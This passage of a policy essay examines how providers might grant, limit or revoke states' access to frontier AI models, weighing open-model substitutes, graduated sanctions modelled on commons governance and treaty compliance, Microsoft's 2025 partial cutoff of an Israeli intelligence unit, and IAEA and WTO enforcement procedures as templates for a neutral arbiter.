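A developer that cannot correct a release later has to think it through beforehand. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay fully open. A frontier model that crosses a set risk threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as the records in medical databases such as UK Biobank do. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

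This suggests that an access guarantee should provide permanent copies of models that pass the tests and revocable access to the rest, which is close to the split that would also serve recipients. The middle tier, in which vetted recipients download a model, is harder because nobody can recall a download. If a researcher breaks the rules of a medical database, its operators can deny them future data, and their employer can add its own penalty. A state that receives a model has no employer to penalize it, and those vetting the state can assess only its current government.

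The tests also have to predict what people will manage to do with a model after its release. Özcan and colleagues concede that, because evaluation is patchy, people may learn that a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it. One developer's caution also doesn't stop others from releasing their models' weights. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of a model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk.

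Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to open at any tier, which would leave most of the world without them. A rule that all access must be irrevocable would exclude those models from any guarantee. A provider that could cut access might still offer them as a hosted service.

### Keeping the recipient to its side

Irrevocable access also requires the provider to deliver everything on the first day, while the recipient must refrain from misuse for years afterwards. If the recipient later breaks the agreement, the provider can protest but has little left to withhold. Canada found itself in this position when India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

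With revocable access, the provider in effect delivers a little each day and can stop. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's sharing deal, the leader hands over one old discovery at a time. This second argument is the stronger reason to keep the power to cut access in cases of breach that a cutoff can punish but not stop, such as secret training on the recipient's own chips.

The threat of a cutoff deters misuse only if the recipient trusts that good conduct will protect its access, and every wrongful cutoff damages that trust. A government that expects to lose access anyway, because of a trade dispute or a rushed security order, has little to lose by breaking the rules. The June 2026 suspension made American threats to cut access more believable, but it also made good conduct seem to offer little protection. A provider that wants the threat to work therefore has its own reason to accept limits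 on when it may cut access.

### What providers will offer if they cannot take it back

Suppose that a provider would gain 10, in money and goodwill, from supplying a frontier model, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that the recipient will seriously misuse it, causing harm of 400. If nobody can intervene, the expected harm is 20 and the provider refuses. If a cutoff would prevent three-quarters of the harm, the expected harm falls to 5 and the provider agrees. An older model that could cause harm of only 100 would have an expected harm of 5 even without a cutoff, so the provider could supply it permanently if it gained more than 5 by doing so.

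On this reasoning, the recipient gains from the provider's power to cut access, because without it the provider would not offer a frontier model at all. The numbers are invented, but what companies release is broadly consistent with them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. OpenAI delayed an open model in 2025 for safety reasons, as Özcan and colleagues note, while it continued to sell access to closed ones.

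The fact that companies keep their best models closed is weak evidence that they fear misuse, because they also want to charge for those models. Many open models trail the frontier simply because their developers do. A government might likewise cite the risk of misuse to keep a power it mainly wants for trade disputes. The argument also assumes that a provider's refusal keeps the capability from the recipient. A refusal or a cutoff achieves much less if a rival has published a model that is nearly as good.

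### Cheap open models and resold access

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for security testing that directs AI models through the steps of a break-in. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission.

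A provider cannot cut off an attacker who runs an open model, because there is no account to close. An attacker who buys resold access still depends on the provider but uses an account in someone else's name, so banning the attacker's own account changes nothing. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell models whose safeguards someone has already defeated. A state cut off for misuse would have at least as many ways to regain access to AI as a criminal gang.

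Open models are also capable enough to do real damage. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks against six releases, at about $1,000 each. Price will not deter anyone from switching to open models. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2, which got about as far as the older of the two Opus models.

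The objection is right about a good deal of misuse. The NCSC said that the attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If an older model is good enough for an attacker, cutting off access to the newest one stops very little. A cutoff can still deny attackers the capabilities that the newest model has and open models lack, and the further behind open models are, the more it denies.

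### How far behind the substitutes are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures open models' lag by taking an open model's score and counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its index of general capability. For cybersecurity, AISI ran its own tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cyber benchmarks.

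| What was compared | Source | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General capability, 3 December 2026, US open models only | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Changed over the period | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
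| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Barry's later figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also caution that some of the scores behind Barry's figure come from only a few benchmarks. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case a government with access to those models would be further ahead than the table suggests.

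To express the lag between open and closed models as a difference in capability, Mozilla compares the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates that a lag of about 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. For shorter tasks, either kind of model is adequate.

A few months can matter a great deal after a sudden advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. Mantell and Stewart report that Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index and that the best open model had reached 160 by October. Anyone shut out of the closed models in April would have waited about half a year for something comparable. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

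Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the interval matters so much. Lambert had argued that if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, cyberattacks would have increased, but only by accelerating existing trends, without creating a new order of danger. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month, with little visible effect. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

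If Lambert is right, a cutoff mostly delays harm that will happen anyway. Delay still helps in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair software. It may help less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and stockpiles can take much longer than a few months to prepare. The cyber measurements don't show how far behind open models are in biology.

A recipient also needs computing power to run a substitute model. If the provider supplies both the model and the computing power, a cutoff removes both, and free model weights are little use to a state with no machines to run them. A recipient with its own data centre could switch much sooner.

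### One gap, two fears

In a hold-up, a provider can extract at most what the recipient would lose from a cutoff, which is the difference in value between the supplied model and its best substitute, plus the expense of switching. That loss is also the largest penalty a cutoff can impose on a recipient that cheats. Anything that makes the recipient less vulnerable to the provider's threats, such as a better open model, therefore also reduces the penalty for cheating.

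In the earlier example, a state that rebuilds its public services around a provider's models would lose 140 if its access were cut and it had no good substitute, or 40 if it had a good open model. Suppose the state would gain 60 by secretly training a forbidden model, and the provider would certainly find out. The threat of losing access would deter the state if it had no good substitute, but not if it had a good open model, because it would then lose less than it gained.

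However, a loss of 140 is too large for the state. If the two sides again settle halfway, the state concedes half of what it stands to lose. Building the services creates a surplus of 60, so it benefits the state only if that loss is below 120. A loss of between 60 and 120 would therefore deter cheating and still leave the state better off for having built the services. If the forbidden model were worth more than 120 to the state, no loss would do both. The loss needed for deterrence is higher when detection is imperfect, and the state can tolerate a larger loss if it can trust the provider not to exploit its position. The state may also be cheating to build its own substitute, in which case the threat of losing access weakens as the secret programme succeeds.

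The size of the gap differs by use. A benefits office can probably manage with a model from four months ago, but an attacker facing well-defended networks may not, because the defenders have newer tools. This favours the provider's case, since a cutoff would hinder the worst misuse more than it would harm ordinary public services. But by the same reasoning, a wrongful cutoff would hurt a recipient most where it uses frontier models to defend its own networks, as India wants to do.

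The gap also changes over time. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. A provider's leverage therefore grows between open releases and drops when a new one comes out.

An international agreement could change the gap much more than that. If it halted frontier development but let open developers continue up to the same limit, as a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose might, the substitutes could catch up within months and the threat of a cutoff would lose most of its force. If it also banned the publication of powerful weights, the threat would keep its force, and recipients would have no alternative.

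## The case for penalties that rise step by step

A full cutoff is only one of the penalties a provider can impose, and it does the most damage if the provider is wrong. Graduated sanctions start small and rise with the gravity or repetition of the offence. Some farming communities have protected scarce water and pasture this way for centuries. With graduated sanctions, an AI provider could respond to a minor or doubtful offence without cutting off the AI that a country's hospitals rely on.

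### Small fines for stolen water

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. The people who used the resource, or guards who answered to them, policed its use and usually punished a first offence lightly.

In Castellón, on Spain's Mediterranean coast, fifteenth-century farmers took canal water in turn. The surviving books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The rules allowed heavy fines, but the guards charged a few pennies at most, depending on the gravity of the offence and probably on what the farmer could afford. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 illegal takings, or 0.8 per cent of those 25,000 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would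 be only about 3 per cent.

Ostrom's explanation is that most people keep to a rule as long as they believe others do too. Even a small fine reassures everyone else that the guards catch offenders. A heavy fine adds little reassurance and may embitter a farmer who broke the rules once to save a dying crop.

Sometimes the rule itself was at fault. A former guard in the Japanese village of Hirano recalled finding thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on common land before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village fined them, but let them pay by donating to the school. Villages like Hirano also imposed harsher penalties, confiscating tools and horses until the offender paid and, in the worst cases, banishing people.

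Ostrom called the principle of graduated sanctions speculative, and AI access differs from irrigation in important ways. A farmer waiting for water could easily see whether the one before him took too much, but misuse of AI is often hidden. An AI provider also doesn't answer to its recipients the way irrigation guards answered to the people they fined. And stealing an hour of water does far less harm than a cyberattack on a power grid.

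### Do states need help or punishment?

Scholars disagree about whether states that break treaties need to be punished. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or expertise to comply, or the required changes take years. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so punishing them would not have helped.

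Similar problems could arise under an access guarantee. A ban on offensive cyber operations may leave it unclear whether a ministry can use the AI to test its own network by attacking it. A government may also be unable to stop a criminal who has stolen a university's login. In both cases the provider would do better to ask what happened, clarify the rule or help with security than to start cutting access.

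Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states comply so well because they mostly sign undemanding treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. A treaty's "depth" is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs heavier punishment.

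They illustrate this with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If either cheats, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment of only two periods. With the numbers they chose, even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Trade history fits the argument, since governments that agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s also made it much harder for an offender to block retaliation.

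Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and they defend their view as a useful working assumption. Downs and colleagues accept that some treaties work with little enforcement. How much punishment an access guarantee needs therefore depends on how much the recipient gives up by complying. Promising not to train a frontier model is a major concession for a state that could build one and believes its security depends on having one, but hardly a concession for a small state that could never afford one.

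A provider often cannot tell at first whether an offence was deliberate. Starting with a question helps it find out, because a government that made an honest mistake has good reason to explain itself and accept help. If the government repeats the offence after the provider has clarified the rule and offered help, an unclear rule or a lack of capacity is a much less convincing excuse.

### A ladder for AI access

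A ladder of penalties for AI access might have seven steps. Which of them a provider can use depends on the form of access.

| Step | Forms of access that permit it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Query and request for an explanation | All, though the provider may have no usage records to ask about | Nothing directly; it can clear up a mistake and warn the recipient |
| Closer logging | Hosted service; remote computing power; controlled hardware that can report its use | Little directly; it makes further misuse easier to detect |
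| Lower usage limits | Hosted service; remote computing power; controlled hardware that can meter its use | Misuse on a large scale, such as mass hacking or a big training run |
| Loss of particular capabilities | Hosted service; controlled hardware with adjustable rules; remote computing power, but only crudely | One kind of misuse, while other uses continue |
| No new models or support | All; for chips, the provider can also refuse replacements | Nothing at once; the recipient gradually falls behind |
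| Suspension | Hosted service; remote computing power; controlled hardware that the provider can disable | All use of the supplied AI, for a limited time |
| Termination | The same forms as suspension | All future use of the supplied AI |

A provider that hosts a model can apply every level of penalty. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, removed one use of the model and left most others available. A provider of remote computing power can refuse certain kinds of job but has less control over what a permitted model does.

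If a provider hands over unencrypted weights, the only penalty it can impose is to refuse new models and support. Encrypted weights on controlled hardware could allow most of the steps, but only if the designers build in the power to impose each one before delivery. If the device can only be switched on or off, the provider must either suspend access or do nothing.

The order of the steps is approximate. A defence ministry might prefer a lower usage limit to losing all help with cybersecurity, while a tax office would hardly notice that loss. Withholding new models harms a recipient little in the first month and more as its old model ages, but only until it can switch to a better open model.

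### How large a penalty has to be

As Downs and colleagues put it, a punishment must hurt the offender at least as much as it could gain from the violation. It need not match the harm done to anyone else. When some offences go undetected, the penalty has to be larger. Let *G* be what a recipient would gain from misuse, *q* the chance that the provider detects it, and *P* what the penalty would then cost the recipient. Misuse doesn't pay if

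*qP* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *P* ≥ *G*/*q*.

With a gain of 10 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of 20 is just enough to offset the gain. This assumes that a recipient keeps its gain even when caught. If it had to give the gain back, a penalty of 10 would be enough. The Japanese villages could confiscate an illegal harvest, but a provider usually cannot take back stolen data or a weapon design.

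Termination that meant a loss of 100 for the recipient would also deter misuse, but would expose innocent recipients to a much larger loss. Suppose the provider wrongly finds 5 per cent of innocent recipients guilty. An innocent recipient then loses 1 on average if the penalty is 20, and 5 if it is termination. A state that expected to gain 3 from the guarantee, before allowing for wrongful penalties, would sign if the penalty were 20 but refuse if it were termination.

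Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence, because good conduct no longer guarantees safety. With a penalty of 20, a recipient that misuses the AI expects to lose 10 and an honest one expects to lose 1. Honesty therefore saves only 9, which is less than the gain of 10. If *f* is the chance that an innocent recipient is found guilty, the condition becomes

*P* ≥ *G*/(*q* − *f*).

When *f* is 5 per cent, the penalty has to rise from 20 to about 22. If *f* were 40 per cent, the penalty would have to rise to 100, and an innocent recipient would lose 40 on average. Once *f* reaches *q*, no penalty is large enough to deter.

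Graduated penalties also let the provider threaten something worse after a first offence. If every offence led to termination, a recipient that had already committed a minor one would have little reason to avoid a major one. Economists call the incentive to stop at the lesser offence marginal deterrence.

Smaller penalties also let a provider act sooner. In the earlier arithmetic, a full cutoff was worthwhile once the chance of misuse passed 10 per cent. Suppose that removing a single capability would cause a tenth as much wrongful harm and prevent half as much misuse. Removing it would be worthwhile once the chance of misuse passed about 2 per cent, so the provider could take this step while waiting for an explanation.

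### Temporary suspension when the evidence is unclear

Even a modest penalty may seem unfair when nobody is sure that an offence took place. Green and Porter (1984) show in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* how cooperation can survive this uncertainty. Their example is a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price falls, a rival may have cheated by producing more, or demand may have dropped.

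In their model, the firms agree in advance on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume cooperating. A firm that secretly produces more earns extra profit now but makes a return to competition more likely. The agreement holds if every firm expects to lose more from that added risk than it gains by cheating.

Surprisingly, price wars still happen although no firm ever cheats. The firms know that cheating doesn't pay, so they can work out that weak demand caused the fall in price. They must go through with the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable again if they ignored low prices whenever everyone seemed innocent. In an example from Green and Porter, with figures close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

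A provider could similarly suspend access for a fixed term after an agreed warning sign and then restore it automatically. If access were worth 2 a week, a recipient suspended for ten weeks would lose 20, which equals the penalty in the simpler version of the deterrence example. In Stafford and Trager's sharing deal, by contrast, any cheating ends cooperation permanently. When evidence is unreliable, permanent punishment would gradually cut off honest recipients. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, only about 36 per cent of them would still have access after twenty years (0.95^20).

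The comparison with a cartel has limits. The firms all see the same price, but a provider may be the only one who can see its usage logs, in which case the recipient could not tell a real warning sign from a pretext. Both sides would need to observe the sign or trust a third party to report it. A price war also hurts every firm, including those doing the punishing, which discourages needless price wars, whereas a provider that suspends one small country may lose little revenue. However, a provider can target the suspected recipient alone, while the firms in the model cannot target a single firm.

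A suspension would be hard to defend to a hospital when both governments thought the alarm was probably false, so automatic suspensions are better suited to services that a recipient can do without for ten weeks. If the recipient held a permanent copy of an older model, the provider could suspend only the newest one.

### Microsoft's partial cutoff of an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft imposed a penalty from the middle of this ladder on part of the Israeli government. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance. According to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), their investigation found that the unit stored and processed vast numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and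 the West Bank.

Nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. The company said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. They did not read the Israeli ministry's data, because Microsoft's privacy rules forbid that in such an investigation.

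In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. The evidence concerned the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the company would keep protecting Israel and other countries in the region from cyberattacks.

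Microsoft withdrew the services it linked to the alleged misuse and left the country's cyber defences in place. It could do this because it knew which subscriptions belonged to the ministry, whereas Anthropic could not reliably identify its foreign users in June 2026. A provider can impose a partial penalty only if it can tell one customer from another and one service from another.

The decision came 50 days after the Guardian's article. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider that promises not to look at what its customers do may have to rely on journalists or informants to discover misuse. An access guarantee that included such a promise would create the same problem.

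The cutoff may also have done little to stop the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDFs access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces a Guardian report in which intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. A customer can easily replace storage if another company will sell it, but would have more trouble replacing a capability that only one or two providers offer.

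Even a narrow penalty can have unexpected effects. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The case relies on six recordings, and al-Muhtadi had asked the court to stop their authentication.

Microsoft investigated the allegation, chose the penalty and imposed it without a ruling from any outside body. According to Adelson (2026), in ynet's *After the storm over the IDF and 8200*, the company announced stricter human rights controls, tougher checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide and new channels for staff to report concerns in June 2026, after the inquiry. These changes may help Microsoft detect misuse earlier, but they do not give customers an independent body to judge allegations against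 them.

### Catastrophic acts and affordable offences

Penalties that always started at the lowest step would not stop a recipient that needed to misuse the AI only once. A state that wanted help with a biological weapon could have its answer before it had replied to the provider's first query. Lighter first penalties can also make small offences worthwhile. Suppose that misuse again brings a gain of 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of detection, but the first penalty is a loss of only 5. By the time the provider catches it, the recipient will on average have offended twice, gaining 20 and losing 5, so it is 15 ahead even if the next penalty is large enough to stop it. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, it would on average have offended ten times by the time it was first penalised.

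Some farmers in Castellón seem to have behaved in this way. Two-thirds of those fined in a year appeared in the book only once, but about 4 per cent appeared more than five times. This was tolerable because the water still went to crops and the harm was small. Low fines also gave the rota some flexibility, since a desperate farmer could take water early and pay a few pennies. Similarly low penalties would not be acceptable for attacks on a power grid, which could do far more harm.

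States may also commit small offences to find out what others will tolerate. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences and required each country to place certain radars on the edge of its territory. Chayes and Chayes recount that the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which arguably broke the rule, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to later build one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. This is a better argument against ignoring small offences than against punishing them lightly, because even a formal query would have shown that the United States was watching.

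Defenders of graduated sanctions can answer much of this objection by starting with a severe penalty for grave acts. Ostrom's principle already ties the penalty to the seriousness of the offence as well as to repetition. An agreement could allow immediate suspension for a first offence that involved weapons work or an attack on another country's hospitals. It could also count related small offences together, so that a recipient could not avoid a heavier penalty by dividing a large operation into minor ones. For offences committed for profit, the first penalty could include repaying the estimated gain.

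Starting with a severe penalty, such as immediate suspension, does not help if the provider detects the act too late or if the recipient values the result more than continued access. For the most dangerous uses, the provider would have to block the capability from the start. Immediate suspension also brings back the risk of wrongful cutoff, because a provider could call almost any offence grave. The agreement would need to define grave acts narrowly in advance, and somebody would still have to decide whether one had occurred.

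## The case for disabling access only after a neutral body rules

An access guarantee could leave the decision to disable access to a neutral body that neither the provider nor the recipient controls. The AI would still have an off switch, but nobody could lawfully use it until the body had found misuse or breach. Access would no longer depend on one government's suspicions, as it did in June 2026, and a recipient that attacked its neighbours could still be cut off.

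No neutral body exists to rule on AI access. But states have long used similar procedures for nuclear assistance, trade retaliation and UN sanctions, and the outcome has often depended on what happens when the deciding body cannot agree.

### From complaint to restoration

Suppose a provider suspects that a recipient's intelligence service has used the provider's model to break into a neighbour's power grid. The provider files a complaint with the neutral body, along with evidence such as usage logs. The recipient then has a set time to answer. It might show that criminals had stolen the accounts, or that its engineers were testing their own network.

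The agreement may allow an interim suspension of access while the body considers the case. The body then rules on whether the offence took place and, if it did, chooses a penalty from the graduated sanctions. Somebody has to carry out the ruling. The losing side may be able to appeal, and the agreement should specify whether the penalty applies during the appeal. A recipient that has served its penalty or fixed the problem also needs a way to regain access. If that requires a new vote, a hostile minority could make a temporary penalty permanent by blocking it.

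Which side this procedure protects depends largely on the standard of proof, the deadline, who executes the ruling, and the default on deadlock.

The standard of proof is how sure the body must be before it acts. In the earlier arithmetic, a cutoff made sense once the probability of misuse passed *W*/(*W* + *M*), where *W* is the harm of a wrongful cutoff and *M* the harm that a justified one prevents. Setting the standard at *s* therefore means counting a wrongful cutoff as *s*/(1 − *s*) times as bad as the misuse a justified one prevents. At 50 per cent the two count equally, and at 90 per cent a wrongful cutoff counts as nine times as bad. Choosing a standard thus involves deciding how much each side's losses matter. An agreement could use a low standard for a brief suspension, which does little damage if mistaken, and a high one for termination.

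A deadline for the ruling helps whichever side is worse off while the case is pending. If access continues until the ruling, the provider wants a quick decision and a guilty recipient wants delay. If access stops when the provider complains, the recipient needs a quick decision, and the provider can win in practice by dragging out the case.

How a ruling is carried out depends on the form of access, and no ruling can disable unencrypted weights. A provider that hosts the model can carry out a ruling within hours, but it can also switch off the model without one, and the neutral body could then only declare the cutoff wrongful. With encrypted weights on controlled hardware, designers could divide the power. They could require a signal from both the provider and the neutral body to disable a device, so that neither could do it alone. If the device instead needed both to keep approving its use,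 either could stop it, which is how licences that lapse by default can work. A third party could also hold the keys. Patell and Guest warn that a state with powerful AI might take back by force whatever it had handed over under such arrangements.

The default on deadlock is what happens to access if the body reaches no decision. If a nine-member body needs six votes to disable access, any four friends of the recipient can protect it, however strong the evidence. If the body instead needs six votes to keep access running, any four opponents can cut off an innocent recipient. Nine members who all vote cannot deadlock under simple majority rule, so the default matters most when the rules require a large majority, give some members a veto, or let seats stay empty.

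### Suspending nuclear assistance

The closest existing model is Article XII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which covers nuclear material and equipment that states receive through the agency. If inspectors find that a state has broken a commitment, such as not using the assistance for military purposes, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to fix the problem "forthwith" and informs all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not do so "within a reasonable time", the Board may order the agency or a member state to reduce or suspend assistance, and may call for the return of materials and equipment.

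The Statute does not set a standard of proof for the Board's finding or define a reasonable time. The Board decides by a majority of those present and voting, so no single state has a veto. If no majority forms, the assistance continues, so the default favours the accused state. A state that disputes the Board's reading of the Statute can go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails.

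The Board depends on others to carry out its decisions. It can call for the return of a reactor's fuel but cannot fetch it. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, writing on sanctions under IAEA safeguards, observe that the agency's formal penalties are practically limited to those in the Statute, and that the specific ones all concern nuclear assistance. A state that can do without this assistance has little to fear from losing it. In June 1994 the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which was obstructing inspections, and North Korea left the agency three days later. The medical exception is worth copying in an access guarantee, because a neutral body could likewise cut off a defence ministry's access to AI while letting hospitals keep theirs.

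The procedure has also moved slowly against Iran. The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. It did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months later. The Board did so because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). A war and several rounds of diplomacy in between also contributed to the delay.

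Iran rejects the finding. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the resolution, proposed by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry said that any supposed non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, after which Iran denied inspectors access. The attacks can explain the loss of access, but not the original finding, which came the day before they began. Even so, one of the states that proposed the resolution had bombed the sites. A recipient of AI would have a similar complaint if its provider both accused it and voted on the verdict.

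### A fuel bank for states that lose their supplier

The IAEA also runs a fuel bank for states that other suppliers have cut off. It stores low-enriched uranium, which most nuclear power plants run on, at a plant in Kazakhstan. The agency's Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). A similar reserve for AI could hold emergency computing power or a backup model, which a neutral body would release after a wrongful cutoff.

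The IAEA will supply a state only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to one of its power plants and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under inspection. The agency must have concluded in its latest safeguards report that the state has not diverted any declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning that state. The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed, and the state pays the full cost of restocking the bank.

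Releasing the fuel therefore does not require a vote by rival governments. But the condition about pending issues makes a state under suspicion ineligible by default. If the Board takes up a safeguards issue and never resolves it, the state stays ineligible, just as it would after a finding of guilt. A similar rule in an access guarantee would let accusers block a recipient's backup supply merely by keeping a complaint open. Limiting how long a complaint could block supply would reduce this risk.

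An earlier draft would have required the Director General to judge why the original supply had stopped. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, doubted in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that the Director General could do this. The agency does not know the terms of commercial fuel contracts, which usually leave disputes to three arbitrators, and arbitration can take months or years. Under the conditions now in force, the Director General must find that exceptional circumstances disrupted the supply, but apparently does not have to decide who broke the contract. A neutral body for AI could do the same and restore a basic service before deciding who was at fault.

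No state is publicly known to have drawn fuel from the bank, so nobody has tested how the Director General would apply these conditions under political pressure.

### Permission to retaliate in a trade dispute

The Dispute Settlement Understanding of 1994 bars members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from punishing one another for breaking trade rules until the WTO authorises it. A panel of experts hears the complaint, and either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven. If the losing state does not change its policy, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators can review the amount of retaliation, which may not exceed the harm the violation causes.

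The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits. It must grant permission unless every member, including the one that asked, agrees to refuse. Under the earlier trade agreement, the GATT, the accused state could block retaliation by withholding its consent. Reversing that default made it much harder for a guilty state to escape retaliation. In almost fifty years under the GATT, governments authorised retaliation only once, for the Netherlands against the United States in the early 1950s, whereas the WTO has authorised it many times.

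The World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes is slow. The usual limits for consultations, a panel, an appeal, a period to comply and arbitration add up to about two and a half years, and many cases take longer. The United States complained about the European Union's rules on banana imports in February 1996 and received permission to retaliate in April 1999. It complained about European subsidies for Airbus in October 2004 and received permission 15 years later, in October 2019. The disputed policy normally stays in place throughout, and retaliation does not compensate the winner for past losses. Such delays may be tolerable in trade, but an AI model could be superseded several times before a procedure like this reached a verdict.

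Since 11 December 2019, the losing side has also been able to stop the procedure altogether by appealing. An appeal needs three judges, and only one was left on that date because the United States had blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, complaining that its members had exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. All seven seats have been empty since the end of November 2020, and the United States was still blocking appointments in 2025.

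Under the rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report until any appeal is over. A state that loses before a panel can therefore stop the case by appealing to a court that has no judges. Without an adopted report, the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The default that favours the accuser is unchanged, but it now takes effect only if the accused state chooses not to appeal.

Some governments have worked around the blockage. In 2020 the European Union, China and a group of other members agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the legal power to retaliate against a state that appeals to the empty court and refuses arbitration. That restores a threat of punishment, but only by letting the accuser act without the final ruling the system was meant to require. If a neutral body for AI stopped working, providers would probably also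 go back to deciding for themselves.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

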